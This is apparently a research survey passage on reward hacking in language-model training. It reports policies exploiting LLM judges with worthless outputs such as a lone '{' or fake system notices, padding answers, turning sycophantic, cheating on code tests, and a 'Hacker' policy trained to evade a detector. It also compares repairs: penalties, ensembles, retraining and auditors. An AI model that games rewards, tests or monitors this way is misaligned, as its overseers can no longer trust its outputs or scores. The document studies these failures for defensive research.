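In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. Exposure has only a small advantage in the last column because the false-positive rate alone rules out patterns that a judge accepts on very few problems and so rarely rewards. Exposure helps most in predicting which of several readily accepted patterns will be exploited first. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation, and if anything the less accurate judges were exploited less.

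The study also repeated a comparison that had puzzled Huang and colleagues, between an off-the-shelf judge and a fine-tuned one. The off-the-shelf judge accepted "{" on 13% of problems and "Thought process:" on 37%, while the fine-tuned judge accepted them on 63% and 61%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. They exploited the off-the-shelf judge only in the one run where some pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92. Because the runs against both judges started from the same policies, a weak policy can't explain the difference.

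Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Across the 12 runs, the number of updates before exploitation was almost inversely proportional to exposure, and the first exploited patterns had earned between 234 and 804 wrong rewards by the time it began. The fitted curve gives about 68 updates at an exposure of 4 and about 144 at 1.92. At the policy's natural propensity, it gives more than 10,000 updates, but that is far outside the range of the data, and the pattern might well vanish first.

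The team's three held-out judges gave similar results. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from 2026, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else. The newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the strings more than 1.5% of the time, so the team didn't train against it.

### Runs with fewer seeded patterns

In the main runs, the worthless strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, much more than one would expect in real data. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with two seeded patterns each, together 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different patterns, and they fixed their predictions before training. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

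| Judge | Seeded pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that an expert check found the answer correct | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | Update 60 |
| | Claim that a theorem proves the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | Update 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | Update 50 |
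| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a theorem proves the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | Update 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first in all six runs. Exploitation always began within the predicted range, but after only 62% to 73% of the number of updates in the central prediction. The policy received wrong rewards faster than the starting exposure implied because the patterns were already becoming more common.

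In four other runs, the team simulated a patch by repeating earlier runs with a program that rejected one of the patterns. They chose the blocked pattern so that exposure and the false-positive rate would predict different first exploits among the remaining patterns. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. When the blocked pattern was the one the policy had exploited before, the policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 or 20 updates later than exploitation had begun in the original run.

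In the fourth run, exposure favoured the fake system notice, but the policy did not use it. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time and also accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers overall, so the notice was hardly better than an ordinary answer. Exposure counts wrong rewards but not the reward the policy could have earned with other answers.

### Why exploitation began on hard problems

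All of the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. The team classed a problem as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight tries, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. In each of twelve pairs, the two runs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven of the pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare.

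Under GRPO, if the judge accepts a fraction q of the 8 responses to a prompt, an accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Wrong acceptances were about equally common on both sets, but each one moved the policy about 2.6 times as much on hard problems.

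Whether training reinforces an exploit also depends on how often the judge rejects the policy's other responses. Suppose the judge accepts "{" 63% of the time and accepts 64% of the policy's ordinary answers to an easy problem. On average, "{" is then rewarded slightly less than an ordinary answer, and training won't make it more common however often the policy writes it. If the judge accepts only 21% of the answers to a hard problem, "{" triples the chance of a reward. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the false-positive rate with the amount by which it exceeds the average acceptance rate, the score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993 compared with 0.974).

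The two sets of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. The difference in advantage remained when the team looked only at problems from one source, but they didn't train separately on those problems.

### The first exploit may not be the last

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four runs where the false-positive rate predicted the wrong pattern, the other seeded pattern took over later. Its exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46, too low for it to come first.

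The same comparison with the group average explains these takeovers. In the runs against Qwen2.5-7B, the judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. At the start it accepted about a fifth of all answers, so both patterns scored well above average. "{" spread first because the policy wrote it more often. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, and only "Thought process:" still had an advantage. By update 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" in both runs.

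A rival exploit can take over only if the policy keeps producing it. In one run against Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the judge was more likely to accept the rival, but the policy had stopped producing it, so the first exploit remained. An audit that considers only exposure could therefore identify the first exploit correctly and still miss the finished model's behaviour.

### Limits of the evidence on exposure

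The 12 exploited runs began from only three starting policies, one for each rotation of the seeded shares, so they are not 12 independent tests. The six later runs each had their own starting policy, which makes the result more convincing. The evidence that a larger share of seeded examples makes exploitation more likely is weaker. Among the core runs, exploitation occurred in none of 112 cases at 0.3%, 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%, and a trend test just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056).

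These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger policies may write worthless answers outside the 14 families. The judges also compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict. A reward model for open-ended conversation gives graded scores, so a policy can raise its score a little at a time, such as by writing slightly longer answers. Counting how often the starting policy writes the finished exploit would then underestimate the risk.

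The absence of a KL penalty probably matters as well. Suppose the starting policy solves a problem 20% of the time and answers "{" 1.2% of the time, and the judge accepts both. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.2, the optimal policy raises the odds of both kinds of answer against rejected ones by the same factor, so correct answers remain far more common and "{" reaches only about 5.5%. If the starting policy never solves the problem, "{" reaches about 64%. A penalty would therefore help much more on problems the policy can sometimes solve than on those it can't.

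The seeding is the hardest limitation to overcome. None of the three control runs without seeded patterns led to exploitation. In a separate unseeded run against the fine-tuned judge from Huang's study, only 5 of the policy's 76,800 responses came from the 14 families, and the policy did not exploit the judge. The experiments therefore show which pattern a policy will exploit first when it already writes several, but not how often ordinary policies begin to exploit their judges.

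The collapsed runs of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues show that policies can find such flaws without seeding. Huang's run lasted longer than 300 updates, and its policy was a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Such a model may write stray symbols more often than the instruction-tuned policy that Lyu and colleagues used, but neither of the earlier studies measured how likely its policy was to write them.

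## Does repairing the reward model stop new exploits?

When Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern that a policy had exploited, the policy soon exploited another. A more thorough repair is to add examples of every known exploit to the preference data and retrain the reward model. In the most direct test of this approach, the policy exploited the retrained model too.

### Exploits in counselling and fiction

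In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on two tasks whose outputs no program can check. In the counselling task, the policy reads a conversation with a patient and writes the counsellor's next reply, and the reward model was fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences. In the fiction task, the policy writes a short story, and the reward model was fitted to people's preferences between stories. Each run made 200 updates with a variant of GRPO, and each update used 16 responses to each of 32 prompts.

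The team measured quality with benchmarks not used in training. In MindEval, one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model scores stories out of 100. The reward kept rising in both tasks, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, and the EQ-Bench score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

The policy's writing had become repetitive. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the reasoning the policy writes before its answer, which the reward model doesn't score. In the fiction task, the share of reasoning texts that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum behind the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%. About half of the fall in the MindEval score came from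 one of its five criteria, which covers natural wording free of stock phrases.

### Penalties written during training

Their remedy, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward while the policy trains. Every five updates, a separate language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits among those that scored above their group's average. It can then add one penalty to a list, such as "Stacked multi-part questions" for replies that ask several things at once, if it finds the habit in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model checks every new response against the whole list, and the policy receives

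reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty comes off the list once no sampled response triggers it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one penalty cancels a habit's advantage if the reward model would otherwise prefer a response with the habit to one without it 62% of the time.

With the penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80, while the EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5. The reward-model scores ended lower than in the runs without penalties. At the end of the unpenalised counselling run, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits on the list, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was below two.

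GLM 5.2 had written the penalties and judged the benchmark, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Both rated the penalised run higher at the end, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, while GLM 5.2 had rated it higher by 0.45. However, all three judges are language models, and the counselling comparison uses only one run of each kind.

Dynalize also acts late. Until a penalty that explicitly covered "Okay" entered the list, the word spread just as it had without Dynalize. The most common habits never disappeared, and their penalties stayed active to the end.

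### Retraining on the exploits already found

Dynalize produces a list of exploits and many responses that show them, which a developer would need to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues used these to build about 15,000 new counselling pairs. Each pair contained two responses to the same prompt. The winner triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the loser triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original set of roughly 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

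The repaired reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the original. When a policy was trained against the repaired model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. As with LLM judges, accuracy on ordinary replies was a poor predictor of whether a policy would exploit the model.

The new exploits overlap with the old ones more than Baldo and colleagues suggest when they describe them as mostly different. Of the 15 penalties in the new run, "Stacked multi-part questions" has the same title as before, and at least five others describe much the same habits as the first list, such as restating the patient's words before asking a question, offering a menu of options, or lecturing on why a technique works. So the corrective pairs failed to remove some of the exploits they targeted. Other exploits look new, including one-word sign-offs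 such as "Night." Many of the original penalties concerned padding, so the corrective pairs may have taught the reward model to overrate short replies.

The lists are a rough measure because a language model wrote them from small samples, and a second run against the original reward model might also have produced a somewhat different list. The drop in MindEval scores is firmer evidence that the repair failed.

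The way the team chose the pairs may have contributed. Every winner scored in the top quarter under the old model, so any bias that no penalty covered was probably at least as common among the new winners as before. The pairs also came from the first policy's responses, and the second policy could move towards different ones.

The team also gave the reward model more of each conversation. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model's input showed whether earlier replies had also begun with "Okay". The benchmark score still declined, and some of the same habits appeared, including stacked questions.

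### Were these exploits discovered or inherited?

Outsiders can't tell how often the psychologists' preferred replies began with "Okay" or asked two questions, because the counselling data are private and the paper doesn't report those counts. Several of the habits could easily be inherited from the preference data. A psychologist comparing two replies might well prefer the one that reflects the patient's words and explains why an exercise helps, and training would then amplify that preference.

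"Okay" is harder to classify. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting one reply with it is harmless, and that the problem is that most replies do. Someone comparing individual replies cannot penalize that repetition, so even sensible labels could lead to it.

The question may be easier to answer for fiction because the preference data, from a collection called LitBench, are public. If the word "galactic" or space settings were more common in the preferred stories than in the rejected ones, the exploit was probably inherited. The fiction run also penalised garbled fragments, such as stray non-English characters mid-sentence. Readers are unlikely to have favoured these, so they are the best candidate for a discovered exploit, although they may have had no effect on the scores of stories that the reward model rated highly for other reasons.

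### What ensembles remove

An older repair is to score each response with several reward models and combine the scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with a gold reward model, following Gao and colleagues. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models from the average score, prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Averaging alone did not prevent it when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under PPO, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty.

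In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed why ensembles of reward models help and where they fail. They pretrained the same network five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. The preference data had not determined the models' scores for much of what a policy might write.

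Ensembles catch errors of this kind because the members don't share them. Suppose five reward models each wrongly accept a worthless pattern 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five accept it only once in 100,000 times, so the lowest of their scores almost always exposes it. But if they all learned the error from the same labels, they accept it together, and taking the lowest score doesn't help.

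In practice, ensemble members share some of their errors. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but some exploits remained in both. Eisenstein and colleagues still saw summaries that were too wordy when they trained for summary quality and too short when they trained for factual consistency, and assistants that overused formulaic answers. Ensembles therefore protect mainly against extrapolation errors and the discovered exploits they cause, since an inherited exploit is in every member's training data. Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys, reduced the compute that ensembles need by sharing most of the network or averaging the members' weights, but the members still learn from the same kind of labels.

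### Searching for exploits before the policy finds them

Disagreement between reward models can also guide a search for errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking policy to write answers that one reward model scores above the average ordinary answer and a second scores very low. The attacks exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that simply repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and its 340-billion-parameter model gave them to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attack's answer was the worse one in 100%, 83% and 79% of sampled pairs for the three models respectively.

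The team then added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an attack as the loser, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, using about three times as much computation. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too alike.

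This result looks better than Baldo's, but the two repairs dealt with different errors. The attacker's reward is highest when the two reward models disagree, so the method finds errors that only one of them has. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss errors that all the reward models share, which would include most exploits inherited from common data. They also found that when they simply trained a policy for too long, its answers were often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. These quirks resemble the habits in Baldo's counselling replies more than gibberish does. One attacker's failure after two rounds also doesn't rule out exploits that a different search would find.

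*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining the reward model with keeping a detector active during policy training. A "Hacker" policy learns to score highly on a fixed reward model while avoiding detection, and an "Auditor" learns to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses during PPO training of the real policy. As a control, the researchers retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses and ran PPO without the Auditor. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three exploits: giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, writing long answers, and cheating on the tests in coding tasks.

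| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO after Bukharin's adversarial training | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| PPO after retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

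Retraining undid about three-quarters of the increase in sycophancy and length, and a little under half of the increase in cheating. This need not conflict with Baldo's result, because Beigi and colleagues measured how often policies used three exploits that the Hacker had already demonstrated, whereas Baldo's team measured overall quality. A repaired reward model can reduce the exploits covered by its new data and still leave others available. Beigi's team say the Auditor keeps an advantage because a policy can eventually get around a one-time fix, but rates for three known exploits can't show whether their policies did so.

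The paper says the Auditor may miss failures that follow the usual direction of human preference or come from faults in the preference data, which suggests that it would struggle with inherited exploits. The Auditor's examples of good answers are mostly the winners from the preference data, after a check against task-specific measures of quality. Its examples of exploits are Hacker responses that score above the human-preferred answer and differ from the losing answer in an unusual direction in the reward model's internal representation.

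Yet sycophancy and length, which the labels partly favour, fell almost to their starting levels. A further test suggests a reason. An Auditor whose examples of exploits depended only on how far a response outscored the human-preferred one did nearly as well, with 38.1% sycophancy and 169 tokens. A response that scores far above anything people chose may reflect a slight preference taken to an extreme, and this criterion would catch it whatever its origin.

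The Auditor stays fixed while the real policy trains, so the policy might learn to fool it too in a longer run. Beigi's team argue that training against the Hacker has prepared the Auditor for ordinary training, which puts less pressure on it.

### Relabelling the policy's own answers

A developer can also use iterated training, in which people compare the policy's new answers and the developer updates the reward model before training the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, and they ran most set-ups with eight random seeds.

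Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains faded after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Training the reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest, probably because a reward model no longer trained on an earlier exploit can start to reward it again. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

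Relabelling collects new preference data on the answers the policy currently writes, where extrapolation errors occur, and nobody has to identify the exploit first. If the policy starts writing gibberish, labellers will mark it as worse. But in Wolf and colleagues' experiments the gold model defined quality, so the labels couldn't be biased. Human labellers who like lists would keep choosing lists, and each round would confirm that inherited preference. The models were also small, with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters.

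Baldo's repair was a single round that used a list of penalties and the old reward model, instead of fresh human judgements, to choose the winners. Its failure therefore doesn't show that several rounds of fresh human judgements would fail, though Wolf's results suggest that they wouldn't remove the problem entirely.

### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

For open-ended tasks, some developers replace the preference model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt that an LLM judge marks as met or not. The obvious repair is then a more accurate judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models checked the judge's verdicts on the same criteria. Every 25 updates,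 the team calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge, weighted by importance, that all three models rejected.

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at update 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training.

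The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. These errors probably matter more than unfair rejections, because training reinforces whatever a judge wrongly accepts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately degraded checkers and scored every response with an exact checker. An overgenerous checker lowered true reward in every replication run, and policies exploited a second checker even more.

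The strong judge didn't solve the whole problem. On the medical run, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the starting model's shorter answers is more convincing than usual.

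Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are a likely cause. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second fell slightly. This is a correlation, and the team did not test the explanation by reweighting the criteria. If it is right, the problem resembles an inherited exploit, because the rubric favoured padding before the policy wrote anything, and a more accurate judge would only apply that preference more faithfully. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the study leaves open what makes judges vulnerable, and introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to find out.

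Baldo's penalties supply the kind of criterion that these rubrics lacked, and they are added after the policy's behaviour shows which criteria are needed. However, they depend on GLM 5.2 recognising a habit as a fault. Its instructions were to report only clear cases and not to flag genuine quality, so it could easily miss a subtle factual error in a fluent reply.

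## Which kind dominates in offline training, and which in online training?

Offline and online training can both pass on exploits from the preference data, and each can add faults of its own, but a developer can't predict from this alone which faults will be most common. Several teams compared the two kinds of training directly in 2024, but most of them measured the quality of the finished policies rather than the source of their faults.

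### The same labels and the same KL budget

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most controlled of these comparisons, which follows the design of Gao's experiments. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on human choices served as the gold standard. It relabelled four public datasets (TL;DR, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and Chatbot Arena) and later evaluated the trained policies. All the main runs used the IPO loss. In the offline runs, the policy trained on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, the policy generated two new responses to each prompt, and a reward model fitted to the relabelled pairs chose the winner. The policies and reward models had 770 million parameters each.

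Under both kinds of training, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At the same KL divergence, policies trained online generally won more often, and their peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. Their lead was largest on summaries and helpfulness. Uneven tuning probably doesn't explain the lead, because the team tried several learning rates, penalties and run lengths offline but only one setting online.

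This design hides inherited exploits. The gold model learned from people's choices, so if those people favoured long answers, it probably does too, and the experiment counts extra length as better quality. The declines at high KL divergence must therefore have another source. In offline training it is likely extrapolation error, but the online curves don't identify it, and neither did Gao's. Online training's lead suggests that the reward model's errors did less damage than offline training's errors did at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. It could also mean that more of the offline policies' KL divergence comes from changes that neither help nor hurt.

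Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied responses | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them, and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The logged responses are poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Win rate only slightly above the starting policy's |
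| Offline policies are worse at judging pairs than a reward model is | Compare each policy's accuracy with the quality of its answers | Reward models were more accurate, but a policy's accuracy didn't predict its quality |
| The loss pushes losing responses down | Train only by imitating the winner of each pair | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

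The shuffling test is the most informative. Offline training on the pairs from an online run, in their original order, makes the same updates as the online run did. When the team shuffled the pairs, the policy saw the same responses with the same labels but usually ended up worse, though light shuffling did no harm. The important factor seems to be whether a label reaches the policy while it is still writing responses of that kind.

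The variety of the data still mattered in some conditions. When the policy only imitated winners, the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. The gap between the two also narrowed on two of three tasks as the policies grew. The team didn't test state-of-the-art models, so the gap may be different for those.

Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the logged pairs correctly and online policies about half, but the online policies wrote better answers. The reward model became less accurate on the online policy's responses as the policy moved away from the preference data, which Tang and colleagues give as a partial explanation of the online decline. A policy can also discover an exploit when the reward model becomes inaccurate in this way, but they didn't examine what the over-optimised policies were writing.

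### Comparisons without a matched budget

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that PPO's best policy for a reward model fitted to the labels also minimises the DPO loss. So if that policy exploits the reward model, DPO could arrive at the same exploit. The converse is false. In their three-response example, which is much like Rafailov's, the DPO loss permits a policy that PPO's KL penalty rules out. The theorem doesn't predict which of the permitted policies training will reach.

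Their experiments on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately, suggest that a single DPO model can have faults of both kinds. The starting policy, a version of Llama-2-7B, answered safely 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4%, while PPO reached 99.5%. The team then repaired DPO step by step:

- Imitating the dataset's safe responses before DPO, which brought the reference policy closer to the preference data, raised the rate to 71.8%.
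- Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%.
- Removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but made the model less helpful.

When both responses in a pair were unsafe, an unsafe one was still marked as preferred, so that part of the fault came from the preference data. The extra imitation stage improved results without any change to the labels, which suggests extrapolation error, although imitating safe responses would also make the starting policy safer.

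The most extreme result came from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Before preference training, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the test problems, with many attempts allowed per problem. After one pass of DPO on correct and incorrect programs, it solved none, and many of its answers were meaningless fragments of code. This failure can't have been learned from the labels, because the preferred programs were correct. PPO reached 22.4%, but its reward came from running the programs on test cases, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. Iterative DPO reached only 3.2%, so training on fresh samples was not enough to prevent the damage.

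*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs and the same starting model, the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2, for both. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across six kinds of test. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse on truthfulness (by 2.5).

The safety advantage comes entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena. The starting model scored 91.8 on safety. After training on Arena's labels, it scored 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. None of the other four datasets moved the score by more than 2 points under either method. Movva's audit found that Arena's voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and the policy learned that preference under both methods. DPO's larger drop doesn't show that offline training inherits more from the preference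 data, because the team didn't match the KL budgets, and DPO ran with a smaller β (0.01, compared with 0.05 for PPO).

Ivison and colleagues also varied β, the weight on PPO's penalty. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, reducing β caused large drops in the average score and in school mathematics, yet the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest at the smallest β. GPT-4 had labelled the preference data and also judges AlpacaEval, so the policy was learning to produce responses GPT-4 prefers while getting worse at tasks with checkable answers. A 70-billion-parameter reward model allowed a smaller β, but training against it for three passes through the prompts instead of one again raised AlpacaEval scores and lowered mathematics and instruction-following scores.

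The rising AlpacaEval score fits an inherited preference for responses that GPT-4 rates highly. The falling mathematics score is harder to classify, because the same preference could have pushed out useful behaviors, or the policy could have found a new flaw in the reward model. The study reports only benchmark scores, which can't distinguish these explanations.

### Coverage and drift

A theoretical result helps explain why offline training suffers more from thin data. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) assume that the reference policy wrote the logged responses, and consider how much more likely another policy can make a response than the reference policy does. The data has global coverage if this ratio stays below some constant for every possible policy, and local coverage if it does so only for policies within a given KL budget. They prove that DPO needs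 global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, while online training with a KL penalty needs only local coverage. This is because the online penalty keeps the policy in the region that the data covers, whereas a policy trained with DPO can have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

They also object that earlier examples of this failure, including Xu's, assume noiseless labels, which would require an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. Their own proof does not make this assumption.

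Local coverage is still a demanding condition. Even with a modest KL divergence of less than 1 from the reference policy, a policy can devote 10% of its output to a response that the reference policy wrote once in 220,000 samples, which makes the response about 22,000 times as likely. Song and colleagues acknowledge the problem and assume that such ratios are reasonably small, so their guarantee doesn't rule out a discovered exploit.

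They also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the logged pairs but has the policy write new responses and applies the KL penalty to those. No model scores the new responses, so the policy has no scorer to exploit. On TL;DR, HyPO won more often than DPO with GPT-4 as judge and stayed closer to the reference policy, and it also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. This suggests that part of DPO's shortfall comes from drift that the logged pairs don't reveal. A later theory paper, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), describes DPO and online training with a reward model as a dichotomy.

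### When PPO mostly learned length

In the WebGPT run described earlier, about 98% of PPO's reward gain came from longer answers. Singhal and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more datasets, Stack and RLCD, and also trained with DPO on all three. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with users' votes as the labels. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different instructions.

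To separate the effect of length from everything else, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length. This reward peaked at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and was lower for shorter or longer answers. The win rates were based on judgments by language models simulating human annotators.

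| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length in tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| After PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same, with three times the KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate of PPO against the starting policy | 58% | 58% | 63% |
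| Win rate of PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

PPO with the length-only reward did about as well as PPO with a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. The simulated annotators' possible preference for longer answers can't fully explain this. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest, those answers were longer than the ones from length-only PPO but won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Removing the KL penalty also reduced the win rate of length-only PPO on these two datasets. They suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Some of the added length may therefore have improved the answers.

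Tripling the KL penalty on WebGPT limited the growth in answer length to 120 tokens instead of 230, but about 85% of the smaller reward gain still came from length. On RLCD, the stricter penalty didn't shorten the answers. So a higher KL penalty can reduce how much the policy learns an inherited exploit, even if that exploit still accounts for most of the reward gain.

The case for length is weakest on Stack, possibly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training. When the team balanced the Stack data so that longer answers did not win more often, PPO wrote shorter answers than the starting policy (148 tokens), and these beat the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time. Balancing failed on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted only 52.6% of labels correctly, so it had learned almost nothing apart from length. On RLCD, the balanced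 reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62, compared with 0.67 before, so the preference for length must have come from something that balancing left in place.

A reward model for harmlessness, trained on Anthropic's data, slightly favoured short answers, and PPO against it didn't lengthen them. The direction of any change in length evidently depends on the labels. But the outputs eventually looked strange, which Singhal and colleagues take as a sign that harmlessness has shallow features of its own.

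On all three datasets, PPO lengthened answers more than DPO did, even though both used the same labels. The KL budgets may have differed, so this doesn't prove that online training amplifies length more in general. The difference may also come from how well each method learns the labels. The separate reward models predicted more labels correctly than DPO's implicit rewards did (62% compared with 57% on WebGPT), and a model that learns the labels better may also learn their biases better.

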